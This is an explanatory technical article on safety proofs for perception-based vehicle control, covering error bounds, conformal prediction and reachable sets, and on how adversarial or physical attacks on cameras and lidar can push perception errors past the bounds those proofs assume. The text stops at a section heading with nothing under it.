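# Adversarial and physical attacks that break the perception error bounds assumed in safety proofs

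## Background: control systems that act on what they perceive

A perception-based control system steers a vehicle or robot using sensor data, such as camera images or the distance measurements of a lidar (a laser scanner). For some of these systems, engineers can prove mathematically that the vehicle will not leave its lane or hit anything. These proofs usually assume that the software interpreting the sensor data never errs by more than a stated amount. Someone who tampers with road signs, cameras or lidar may be able to make it err by more than the proof assumes. The subject therefore draws on both control theory and computer security.

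### The loop

A car that keeps its lane and brakes for obstacles is an example of a control system that acts on what it perceives. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) studies a very similar car. One neural network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and another finds the lane markings and estimates how far the car is from the lane's centre.

The *state* is the list of quantities that describe the car and its surroundings for the controller: position, speed, heading, sideways distance from the lane's centre, distance to the nearest obstacle. The car's computer has no direct access to these numbers. It receives an *observation*, the raw sensor data, perhaps an image of 800 by 600 pixels. A *perception map*, nowadays usually a neural network that engineers have trained on many examples, turns the observation into an estimate of some part of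 the state. From the estimate the *controller* computes steering, throttle and brake commands. The *dynamics*, meaning the physics of mass, tyres and road, then determine the next state, and the next observation comes from there. In symbols, with k counting the cycles:

- observation: zₖ = q(xₖ)
- estimate: yₖ = p(zₖ)
- command: uₖ = K(yₖ)
- next state: xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

The function q stands for everything that turns a situation on the road into an image. Engineers know f fairly well, design K, and train p, which they can run as often as they like, but nobody can write q down. It also depends on more than the state, since the same car in the same place produces a different image in fog. Miao and colleagues therefore give perception a second input, the environment, which includes conditions such as light and rain.

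Engineers call this cycle a *closed loop*. If the estimate puts the car 0.3 m too far to the left, the controller steers right and the camera takes the next image from the wrong position, so the error affects later images as well as the current command. A full self-driving system has more stages, including route planning between perception and control, and each stage relies on the output of the one before. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on vehicle perception, describe this reliance as a trust assumption throughout the pipeline.

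A state is safe if it meets the safety requirement, and the *safe set* contains all such states. Miao and colleagues count a state as unsafe if the car is half a lane's width or more from the lane's centre. In the running example, the safe set also excludes every state in which the car touches an obstacle.

### Three kinds of perception error

*Perception error* is the difference between the estimated and the true value of whatever the perception map estimates. For a measured quantity such as distance, the error is found by subtraction. If an obstacle is 40 m away and the estimate is 40.5 m, the error is 0.5 m. A designer can use that number, for example by making the car keep an extra half metre of distance.

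If the perception map labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the error has no size, unlike an error in a numerical estimate. One can score a correct label 0 and a wrong one 1, but a bound of 1 then permits every mistake and any smaller bound permits none, so there is no intermediate error for a safety margin to absorb.

Errors about whether an obstacle exists are worse still. A missed obstacle has no estimated distance, and an invented one (a "ghost") has no true distance, so the distance error can't be calculated in either case. A designer could treat a missed obstacle as if it stood at the far end of the sensor's range, say at 150 m, but then missing an obstacle at 40 m is an error of 110 m. A car that kept a margin of 110 m against every estimate would hardly move in traffic.

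These kinds of error can overlap. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, note that a large position error can count as both a miss and a ghost, depending on how the software pairs detections with real objects. They also argue that no universal threshold separates safe from unsafe errors, because the same error can be harmless in one situation and fatal in another. As benchmarks, they suggest about 1 m for position errors and about 3 m/s for speed errors. A 1 m error is half a lane, enough to confuse a pedestrian on the road with one beside it.

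The danger of a perception error also depends on its direction. An obstacle that appears too close makes the car brake early. Buerkle and colleagues regard such errors as typically uncritical, and say the same of ghosts, which they think mainly reduce comfort. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), however, lists ghosts as safety-critical mistakes, along with misses. The second view seems better when there may be an attacker. A ghost on an empty road delays the car by a few seconds, but a ghost just ahead of a car with a lorry close behind it can cause a collision, and an attacker may have some control over where the ghost appears. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) accordingly sorts both misses and ghosts by whether the obstacle lies in the car's path.

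Researchers who want guarantees about more than measured quantities tend to use separate tools for different kinds of error. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the output of perception as the true world plus an error. They model inaccurate measurements as random noise and missed detections as random switching between modes, in the simplest case between having a measurement and having none. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) gives object detectors separate statistical guarantees for finding enough objects, locating them and labelling them. Most of the proofs discussed here use a single numerical bound, which suits distances, lane offsets and headings.

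### Why designers bound the error

The most direct way to prove safety would be to describe every image the road can produce and check what the car does with each. *CAMUS* (2019) identifies two obstacles. First, every array of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and nobody can describe which ones. Second, verifying that the software detected all pedestrians requires knowing where they are, and the image alone does not provide that information in any formal sense. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing such systems, calls a formal specification of perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

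*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) reviews substitutes for the real world. Physical models of cameras and lidar are simple enough to analyse, but they leave out effects such as laser beams bouncing off one surface onto another. Trained image generators capture more real-world detail, but verifying a closed loop pixel by pixel does not scale well, and it remains doubtful whether a generator is a valid substitute for real roads.

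So designers go round the problem. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, write

p(zₖ) = Cxₖ + eₖ

where C picks out the part of the state that the perception map estimates (position, say, but not speed) and eₖ is the perception error. The camera, the scene and the neural network all disappear into e. What is left looks like an ordinary noisy sensor, and control theory has a large stock of methods for those. An 800 by 600 colour image contains 1.44 million values; in its place the designer has one or two error terms and needs only a limit on their size. That limit is the *error bound*, γ, which engineers usually compute from recorded runs with known true states.

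### The form of the guarantee

With the bound in place, a designer can prove a *conditional guarantee* that the system stays in the safe set if the perception error stays within γ. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the general pattern as E, M ⊨ P, which reads "in environment E, system M has property P", and includes E to make the assumptions explicit. Yun and Azizan (2025) write in *ATOM-CBF* that one well-known family of such methods guarantees safety "provided the perception error is bounded and known", but that the true error can far exceed the assumed bound on unfamiliar inputs.

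For example, suppose the car needs at most 40 m to stop, including delays, and the error bound γ is 0.5 m. The controller brakes as soon as the estimated distance is 40.5 m or less. When the true distance reaches 40 m, the estimate is at most 40.5 m, so the car is braking by then and stops in time. If the estimate is instead 3 m too long, the car starts braking at a true distance of 37.5 m. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the car stops in time, because it assumes an error of at most 0.5 m.

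Real systems have more variables and longer time horizons. One common technique computes, for each time step in turn, a *reachable set* containing every state the system can reach at that step under the assumptions. The designer then checks that none of these sets contains an unsafe state. If the true error is larger than the error assumed in the computation, the car may end up outside the sets.

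Miao and colleagues split the safety guarantee into two conditions, which helps locate what an attack breaks. They use a *perception contract*, which assigns to each true state a set of permitted estimates instead of a single number. *Correctness* requires that the controller keep the car safe given any permitted estimate, which can be proved mathematically. *Conformance* requires that the real perception software produce only permitted estimates, and the only evidence for this is data. In simulations with no attacker, they took 45 scenarios, in various weather conditions, in which the original car had violated safety. A correction method built on such contracts kept the car safe in 33 of them. They trace the other 12 to failures of conformance.

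The proof guarantees safety only while the perception error stays within the bound. A car whose error exceeds the bound may still avoid a crash, and finding out what it does takes a separate investigation. In the example above, 40 m may be the stopping distance on a wet road. On a dry road the car may need only 30 m, and then it stops with 7.5 m to spare despite the 3 m error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites tests in which attacks made the perception component miss its target more than 70% of the time but did not affect the vehicle's behaviour once tracking, planning and control were also running. It also cites road-surface patterns that pulled cars out of their lanes before a driver could react.

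### Accidents and attacks

Fog, glare and worn lane markings cause accidental perception errors, and the frequency of these errors depends on how often those conditions occur. An attacker, by contrast, chooses conditions because they cause errors. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar distinction. It limits the field to deliberate attacks and excludes inaccuracy that comes from flaws in design or implementation.

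In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so they would almost always make this system look like one that never fails. Someone who searches for the failure may find it quickly. Average behaviour is easy to estimate from a few hundred or thousand samples, but sampling does not work for worst-case behaviour, and computing it exactly is usually infeasible.

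Dean and colleagues prove their result under "adversarial noise models", which in control theory means the worst sequence of errors *within the bound*. A reader from computer security might take the phrase to cover attackers in general, but the result does not cover an attacker who causes errors larger than the bound, as someone with a can of paint could.

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. In the classic case, the change is too small for people to notice. Carlini and colleagues give the usual formal definition, in which an altered input x′ is adversarial if its distance from the natural input x is at most ε and the system gets it wrong. The number ε is the *perturbation budget*. Under the most common distance measure, the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε. The budget ε limits the change to the perception map's input,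 whereas γ limits the error in its output, and a small ε does not by itself imply a small error.

A budget is one part of a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any error or a particular one, such as making an obstacle seem further away than it is. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model completely. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. *Grey-box* attacks lie between the two. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker has full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret. An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing such rates across threat models or goals.

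Carlini and colleagues remark that people may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. But they see a second use for considering the worst case. If a capable attacker who is trying hard cannot make a system fail, that is strong evidence that it will not fail by chance either.

Finally, attacks differ in where the change happens. A *digital* attack alters pixel values after the camera has captured the image, so outside a laboratory the attacker needs access to the car's data. Other attacks don't tamper with the data directly, and *AD²* (2026) divides them into two kinds. Physical attacks modify or create objects in the surroundings, while physics-based attacks exploit weaknesses in the sensor hardware, for instance with sound or electromagnetic interference. An attack that uses light can be either kind, depending on whether the attacker shines the light on a sign or into a sensor.

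Physical changes are harder to get right because the attacker cannot set pixels one by one, and the effect has to survive changes in distance, angle and lighting as well as the limits of the camera. But the change need not be small. A sticker alters a few pixels greatly and leaves the rest alone, so a limit on how much each pixel can change describes it badly. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change model matches real threats poorly, but defend it as a minimum test because a system that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too.

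Digital and physical attacks carry different weight for a safety proof. A digital attack on a recorded image can show that some input drives the perception error past the bound γ, while a physical attack can show that a person at the roadside can produce that input. Most of the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed tested their attacks in simulation or on recorded data, and only some of them went on to physical trials.

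## How an error bound is measured and used in a safety proof

A conditional guarantee applies only while the perception error stays within a bound γ, which the designer has to estimate from data. One way is to measure how quickly the perception map's error grows as the car moves away from the situations in its training data. This yields a worst-case bound, provided the error changes smoothly. Another way is to record many complete runs, rank them by their errors, and set γ to an error near the high end of the ranking. This bound holds with a stated probability, provided the next run resembles the recorded ones.

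### A bound from smoothness near the training data

Dean and colleagues consider a vehicle whose dynamics are linear and fully known, so that the camera is the only mystery. They train a perception map on images with known true states and then describe its error with three numbers:

- R₀ is the largest perception error at the training points themselves.
- S, the slope bound, limits how fast the error can change with distance from a training point. If S = 0.1, a car 1 m from a training point has an error at most 0.1 m larger than at that point.
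- r is the radius around each training point within which S applies.

Write D for the car's greatest distance from the matching training points during a run. As long as D is no more than r, the perception error e satisfies

‖e‖ ≤ R₀ + S·D  (1)

where the double bars stand for the largest size reached during the run.

To estimate S, the designer collects a second data set with many samples around each training point. For each sample, one divides the change in error by the distance from the training point, and the largest result is the observed slope Ŝ. A finite sample can miss the steepest spot, so Dean and colleagues add a margin. Suppose that no point in the region is further than h from a sample, and that the steepest slope occurs at least a distance τ from the training point. Then

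S ≤ Ŝ(1 + h/τ) + L·h/τ

where L limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby points. With Ŝ = 0.08, h = 5 cm, τ = 50 cm and L = 0.12, the margin brings S to 0.1.

The number of samples depends on the number of state variables, not the number of pixels. At a spacing of 5 cm and a radius of 1 m, a grid needs roughly 400 points per training point for two state variables and 160,000 for four. The method's weakness is that it assumes a value for L, so at least one number in the bound is not measured. Dean and colleagues point out that estimating such a constant would require further smoothness assumptions.

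The set-up also assumes that the image depends only on the state. Dean and colleagues expect many of their results to extend to disturbances that have a limited effect on the perception map, such as random pixel noise or small occlusions. But S describes only how the error changes as the car moves, so it does not cover the error caused by an altered road sign, which changes the image without the car moving.

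### How the error bound and the state bound support each other

Inequality (1) is useful only if the car stays near the training data, but whether it does depends on the perception error, because the controller acts on the estimates.

The closed-loop sensitivity, ‖Φ‖, is the largest deviation that any sequence of perception errors of at most one unit each can cause. With ‖Φ‖ = 2, errors of up to 10 cm can push the car up to 20 cm off course. Dean and colleagues compute ‖Φ‖ with *system level synthesis*, a method that writes each state as a weighted sum of all earlier disturbances and perception errors. The designer chooses the weights directly, within the limits set by the dynamics, and then recovers the controller that produces them. For a single state variable, ‖Φ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights on the perception errors.

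Let d be the nominal deviation: how far the car would get from its training data with perfect perception, because of its planned route and disturbances such as wind. Then

D ≤ d + ‖Φ‖·‖e‖  (2)

Putting (1) into (2) gives

D ≤ d + ‖Φ‖(R₀ + S·D)

and, if S‖Φ‖ is less than 1, collecting the terms in D gives

D ≤ (d + ‖Φ‖R₀) / (1 − S‖Φ‖)

Putting this back into (1) gives the error bound:

γ = (S·d + R₀) / (1 − S‖Φ‖)

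The formula printed in the paper omits the S in front of d, although the paper's proof leads to the version above. The printed formula's γ is valid but larger than necessary for S below 1, and would be too small for S above 1.

The denominator is there because perception errors can cause further errors. A perception error of 1 cm can move the car by ‖Φ‖ cm, which can add S‖Φ‖ cm of new error, which moves the car again, and so on. If S‖Φ‖ is below 1, each round adds less error than the last and the total stays finite.

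One check remains. The slope S applies only within the radius r, so the limit on D must not exceed r. Rearranged, this is the condition in Dean and colleagues' theorem:

‖Φ‖ ≤ (1 − d/r) / (S + R₀/r)

Each state depends only on earlier errors. If the car has been within the radius so far, its errors so far have been within γ, so its next state is within the radius too. The same argument then applies to the next step. This is why the proof isn't circular, even though the car stays near the data because the error is small, and the error is small because the car stays near the data.

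Now for some numbers. Take S = 0.1, R₀ = 0.05 m, d = 0.2 m, r = 1 m and ‖Φ‖ = 2. The denominator is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so

γ = (0.02 + 0.05) / 0.8 = 0.0875 m

D ≤ (0.2 + 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.375 m

The two limits are consistent. A deviation of 0.375 m allows an error of 0.05 + 0.0375 = 0.0875 m, and an error of that size allows a deviation of 0.2 + 0.175 = 0.375 m. The car stays well inside the 1 m radius, and it would stay within that radius for any sensitivity up to about 5.3.

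Suppose instead that an attacker causes a perception error of 2 m. Inequality (2) still applies, whatever causes the error, but it now permits a deviation of 0.2 + 2 × 2 = 4.2 m. The car might not deviate that far, but 4.2 m is far outside the region where anyone measured S. Inequality (1) therefore no longer limits the error, and perception may be poor there even after the attack stops.

A much smaller error is enough to lose the guarantee. By (2), the car is certain to stay within 1 m of its training data only while the error is at most 0.4 m. If the error is between 0.0875 m and 0.4 m, the car stays in the measured region but may deviate by more than the 0.375 m that a designer may have used to set the safety margin.

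In general, a cleverer proof can't remove the requirement that S‖Φ‖ be less than 1. Dean and colleagues describe a class of systems for which some error function with slope S destabilises the car as soon as the requirement fails. The designer also can't make ‖Φ‖ as small as they like. A controller that ignores the camera is unaffected by its errors but can't follow a road, and lower sensitivity to perception errors generally means that the car follows its route less closely.

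The experiments used synthetic images and the CARLA driving simulator. Perception came from either a neural network trained on about 30,000 images or a system that locates the camera by matching visual features. The simulated vehicle moved like a point mass around a fixed course. Across 200 runs per set-up, with no attacks, controllers that met the condition kept the vehicle near the training data. Conventional controllers let it drift away until perception failed, which caused control to fail too.

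The more recent *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single slope with a smooth curve fitted above perception errors recorded at many states, so the bound is small where perception is accurate and larger elsewhere. The method handles nonlinear dynamics and images of 512 by 512 pixels, and its controller steers towards places with small errors when the task requires better information. However, the fitting procedure may leave some outliers above the curve. Of 750 simulated car runs, 1.6% violated a constraint. The proof excludes such violations if its assumptions hold, so in those runs the error bound, another assumption or the numerical solution must have failed. Leeman and colleagues describe the bound as most reliable near the calibration data, and they recalibrate it for each new environment.

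### A bound from ranked calibration data

The largest possible error is hard to estimate from a sample. Dean and colleagues note that the bootstrap, a standard method that resamples existing data, typically doesn't even give a consistent estimate of a maximum. *Conformal prediction* gives a weaker guarantee, using past errors to compute a limit that the next error will stay within with a chosen probability.

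Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the basic version, which goes as follows:

1. Train the perception map on one set of data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Apply it to N fresh samples with known true states, the *calibration data*, and record the error on each.
3. Sort the N errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose α, the acceptable probability of failure, and take as γ the error with rank ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

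For 1,000 calibration errors and α = 5%, the formula gives 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so γ is the 951st error in the list.

The reasoning needs only one assumption, *exchangeability*: the new sample and the calibration samples could come in any order without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, for example. Now add the new error to the 1,000 old ones. Under exchangeability it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks. It is no larger than the 951st of the old errors if it takes one of the lowest 951 ranks, and the probability of that is 951/1,001, or just over 95%. This probability is the *coverage*. (Ties can only raise it.)

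The argument makes no assumptions about the neural network, the camera or the shape of the error distribution, and it doesn't require estimating a slope or assuming a value for L. If the perception map is inaccurate, γ is large. The argument relies entirely on exchangeability, and an attacker who acts only on the new run violates this assumption.

If there are too few calibration samples, the formula gives a rank above N, the list has no such error, and the only valid bound is infinite. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum number of samples as (1−α)/α, which is 19 for 95% coverage, 999 for 99.9% and 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million. The failure rate of one in a billion that Carlini and colleagues imagine would require almost a billion samples.

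The 95% is also an average over both the new sample and the draw of the calibration data. A designer who has collected 1,000 errors has one γ, whose true coverage may be somewhat above or below 95%. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of this true coverage for continuous errors. Under that distribution, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 samples and about 2.1 points for 100. A cautious designer can ask for 99% confidence that the true coverage is at least 95%. The simplest correction in the paper then moves γ from the 951st smallest of the 1,000 errors to the 999th smallest, though less conservative corrections exist.

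A variant of the method works even when errors can't be measured as a numerical distance. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that taxis using a camera, and divides its possible states into a finite list. Perception returns a set of states, rather than a best guess and a margin, and the set contains the true state with a chosen probability. A safety component permits an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set. When no action qualifies, the aircraft has to stop or hand over to a person. The probability that the set contains the true state also depends on exchangeability between the calibration data and future data.

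### Why a whole run counts as one sample

A car that records ten images a second for five seconds produces 50 errors. These cannot be treated as 50 calibration samples, and 1,000 such runs would not supply 50,000, because the images are not exchangeable. Shuffling them would change their joint probability. Consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so if the estimate is too long in one, it is probably too long in the next. Images from a straight stretch also differ systematically from images of a corner.

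A safety proof needs the error to stay within γ throughout the run. If the error on each image independently had a 95% chance of being within γ, it would be within γ on all 50 images in only about 8% of runs.

The usual remedy is to take the largest error from each run and rank these values from smallest to largest. The errors within a run may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. With 1,000 runs, γ is the 951st value in the ranking, and the probability that the error stays within γ throughout a new run is at least 95%.

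One could instead compute a separate bound for each of the 50 time steps and add up the probabilities of failure. To keep the total at 5%, each step may fail with a probability of 0.1%. With 1,000 runs, the formula then sets the bound for each step to the largest error recorded at that step. Such bounds are valid but tend to be wide, and Geng and colleagues note that they get worse as runs get longer.

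### From the error bound to reachable sets

A toy example shows how γ enters the calculation of reachable sets. Let x be the car's sideways distance from the lane's centre, and suppose that in each cycle the controller removes half of the distance it perceives. If e is the perception error, the next position is

x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e

Suppose the car starts within 0.2 m of the centre and γ is 0.1 m. After one cycle it is within 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m, after two within 0.125 m, and after three within 0.1125 m, with the bound approaching 0.1 m. Each of these intervals is a reachable set. If none of them touches the edge of the lane, the car is safe against every sequence of errors within γ.

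Real dynamics are nonlinear, so software usually can't compute reachable sets exactly. Instead, it encloses them in simpler shapes that are slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next step and grows. If the enclosing shape stays clear of a wall, this proves that the car can't hit the wall under the assumptions made, but a shape that touches the wall may touch it only because of the excess.

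Geng and colleagues prove that the error bound's probability guarantee also holds for the reachable sets. The true state can leave its reachable set only if an earlier perception error exceeded the bound. Errors exceed the bound in at most 5% of runs, so the reachable sets contain the car's true state at every step in at least 95% of runs.

### The racing car

Geng and colleagues applied this method to a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car driving round a corner between walls. The car's lidar returns 21 distance measurements per scan, which a neural network uses to estimate the car's distance from a reference path and its heading error. A filter then smooths these two estimates using the car's known dynamics. The controller adds them and steers fully left or fully right, by 15 degrees, depending on the sign of the sum. Because the controller uses only the sum, they bound the error in the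 sum.

They simulated 4,000 runs of 50 steps each, at ten steps a second, and split them as follows:

| Runs | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | dividing the track into regions |
| 1,000 | computing an error bound for each region |
| 2,000 | testing the bounds |

Perception was much worse near the corner than on the straight, so a single γ large enough to cover the corner would be needlessly large everywhere else. The researchers therefore divided the track into rectangular regions, each with its own bound, and used a search procedure to place the cuts. Each run's score in a region is its largest error while the car is there. The researchers split the permitted 5% of failures among the regions so that the total for a whole run stays at 5%. With nine regions and equal shares, the bound in a region that all 1,000 runs cross would be the 996th smallest of their scores. The search procedure used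 1,000 runs to place the cuts. Errors that helped shape the regions are no longer exchangeable with new ones, so the researchers computed the bounds from another 1,000 runs.

The steering makes the reachable sets hard to compute. Whenever the possible values of the sum include zero, the car might steer either way, and the software has to track both possibilities. There are soon too many branches to track, so the software merges similar ones and keeps at most 300 at each step.

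With nine regions, the errors stayed within their bounds in 97.5% of the test runs, against a target of 95%. Geng and colleagues attribute the surplus to the conservative way the regions' failure probabilities are added. The smallest distance between the reachable sets and any wall was 20.95 cm with nine regions, 21.12 cm with eight, and at best 19.99 cm with bounds that varied with time instead of position. The nine-region calculation took 212.5 hours.

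So the result is a distance of about 21 cm from the walls with a probability of at least 95%, for runs like the calibration runs. Those had a good deal in common:

- All of them were simulated and went round the same corner.
- All began in a box of 0.2 by 1 m in the middle of the first corridor.
- The throttle was fixed, and each run lasted five seconds.
- The same perception software and the same controller drove the car every time.

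Geng and colleagues do not mention other vehicles, rearranged walls or falsified lidar measurements among these conditions. A probability of 95% per five-second run is also far below what a road vehicle would need. Over 20 such runs, we would expect the proof to stop applying in up to one.

In another experiment from the same study, Geng and colleagues used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must get up a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from images. They trained it on images with varying contrast but collected the calibration runs with blurred images. The errors became much larger at some positions, the bounds grew to match, and coverage in test runs with the same blur was still about 95%. Conformal prediction can therefore work under conditions absent from the training data if the calibration runs contain those conditions in the same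 proportion as in operation.

### When using the bound changes the runs

The racing car's controller doesn't use the error bound, which appears only in the analysis, so the car drives the same way before and after calibration. Many other designs feed the bound γ back into the controller, perhaps to keep the car farther from obstacles. The car then takes different routes and sees obstacles from different angles, so its errors may no longer resemble the calibration errors.

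Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. They studied a four-legged robot that walks among chairs and uses a vision system to draw a box around each obstacle. To address the shift, they count a whole environment, such as a room, as one sample. Its score is the smallest amount by which the boxes must be enlarged to enclose all the obstacles, whichever position the robot sees them from. This score doesn't depend on the route, so the robot can use the bound to choose one. They check only a fixed set of positions, because checking all of them is infeasible.

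In 100 new simulated rooms, the share of rooms in which the robot mistook an obstacle for free space stayed below the chosen limit. A comparison method that also used conformal prediction, but averaged over positions, exceeded the limit at every setting tested. Taking the worst position in each room leads to larger boxes, and the robot completed somewhat fewer tasks.

The other option is to recalibrate the error bound. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) build a safety filter that relies on an estimated state. A *control barrier-value function* assigns each state a number that is not negative if some control can still keep the system safe for the rest of the run. The filter keeps the controller's command if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with the closest safe command. To allow for estimation errors, Jahanshahi and Chen enlarge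 every obstacle by the error bound, plus a small margin for error growth between measurements.

The example is a vehicle moving in two dimensions that steers between round obstacles using only noisy measurements of its position. Each of 500 calibration runs gives one value, the largest error in that run. The rule for 95% coverage sets the error bound at the 476th smallest of these values, which was 0.0742, compared with an obstacle radius of 2. The theorem then gives a probability of at least 95% that the vehicle's true position stays clear of the obstacles for the whole five-second run.

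Jahanshahi and Chen explicitly assume exchangeability, so the calibration runs and the future run must come from the same closed-loop process, with the same controller, filter and kinds of noise. They add that the guarantee holds on average over such runs, not for any particular run. Because the filter uses the bound, they repeat the calibration with the new filter until the bound stops changing. In their example, the control input cancels out of the estimation error, so the bound doesn't depend on the filter and the example can't show whether the repeated calibration converges in harder cases.

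The same difficulty arises outside perception. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) studies a safety filter for adaptive cruise control that reads the true state from the simulator. If the designer changes the filter based on a bound calibrated over whole runs, the distribution of runs also changes, so the designer needs either fresh calibration data or a separate limit on the size of the change. The designer can at least measure this shift by testing the new filter in as many runs as necessary.

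## Why a bound measured on ordinary runs does not cover an attacker

A designer who changes a safety filter can record new runs and measure the error bound γ again. An attacker changes the perception errors too, but nobody can record the attacked runs before the attack happens. The guarantee then fails in the following way:

1. The proof shows that the car stays in the safe set during any run whose perception error never exceeds γ.
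2. The designer computes γ from ordinary runs and then fixes it.
3. The attacker acts afterwards, on a run of their own choosing, and tries to make the error large.
4. The attacked run therefore differs systematically from the calibration runs. It isn't exchangeable with them, so its error no longer has a probability of at least 1 − α of staying within γ.
5. Without that probability, there is no evidence that the error stays within γ, and the proof needs it to.

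Safety proofs often consider a worst case, which makes it easy to overlook that their error bounds may not cover an attacker. The safety filter of Jahanshahi and Chen, for example, guards against every estimation error up to its calibrated bound, combined with the most harmful disturbance within stated limits. But in the calibration runs, the simulator drew the noise at random from a fixed range. An attacker trying to mislead the estimator may cause a larger error than the theorem covers.

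### What happens to the ranking

In the earlier example, γ is the 951st smallest of 1,000 calibration errors. If none of those errors came near 3 m, and an attacker makes an obstacle appear 3 m too far away, the new error always ranks 1,001st instead of being equally likely to take any rank. Coverage is then zero, even though the designer did every calculation correctly.

Coverage under attack is the fraction of errors under attack that are no larger than γ. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for software that detects network intrusions, and notes that the fraction can fall towards zero. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) also states that attacks often significantly reduce coverage.

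Qian and Xing (2025) show in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that the designer can restore exchangeability by also attacking the calibration runs, if those attacks are as strong as the later attack. The designer doesn't know that strength in advance, so Qian and Xing accept coverage within a tolerance band, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%.

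Even when a conformal method keeps its coverage under attack, its prediction sets may be too large to be useful. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested three conformal methods on image classifiers under strong attack. All three kept good coverage, but only by returning sets that contained nearly every possible label. If γ grew in the same way, a car would have to brake for everything.

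### A limit on the loss of coverage

Suppose perception errors follow a probability distribution P on ordinary runs and Q under attack. The *total variation distance*, TV(P,Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and 1 if some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other.

"The error stays within γ" is one such event. When Q replaces P, its probability can fall by at most TV(P,Q), so

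coverage under attack ≥ 1 − α − TV(P,Q)

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) derives this limit for distribution shifts in general. If the attacker knows γ and adapts to it, Q depends on γ, so one has to use the largest distance the attacker can produce.

For α = 5%, a distance of 0.02 leaves a guaranteed coverage of 93%, and a distance of 0.5 leaves 45%. At a distance of 0.95 or more, the guaranteed coverage is zero or negative, so the guarantee is empty.

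Against a successful attacker, the inequality is close to exact. Suppose γ covers exactly 95% of ordinary runs and an attack works in 70% of runs. Every success causes a larger error than ordinary driving ever does, and the other 30% of runs stay ordinary. The distance is then 0.7, the guaranteed coverage is 25%, and the true coverage is 30% of 95%, or 28.5%.

For other kinds of change, the inequality can be far too pessimistic. If a software update rounded every error to a whole number of millimetres, the total variation distance would be 1, because an ordinary error is almost never exactly a whole number of millimetres. The inequality would then guarantee no coverage, even though actual coverage would hardly change. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only events of the form "the error is at most t", and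 gives an example where this distance supports 90% coverage while total variation supports none. This refinement doesn't help much against an attacker who wants large errors. In the example of the attack that works in 70% of runs, both distances are 0.7.

P and Q describe errors, not images. A new sticker on a road sign may make every image distinguishable from the calibration images, but if the perception map ignores the sticker, the errors stay the same and no coverage is lost. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) make this point about high-dimensional data in general in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. They also prove a limit on the loss of coverage that holds even when runs depend on each other. This limit depends on how much the joint distribution of all the errors changes when the new run swaps places with a calibration run.

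One remedy for gradual change is to give less weight to the calibration data that probably differ most from the new case, such as old recordings. In an attack, all the calibration runs may differ from the new one. If the designer gives all of them very little weight, the method returns an infinite bound.

The designer also cannot work out TV(P,Q) beforehand. Correia and Louizos call estimating it impractical unless both probability densities are available, and their substitutes need samples from the new conditions. A shift is easier to handle when the designer causes it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses scores that shift because the controller has changed, and raises the threshold by a limit on how much any score can increase. The designer has both controllers and can try to derive this limit, but has to assume one for an attacker.

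### One attacked trip in a thousand

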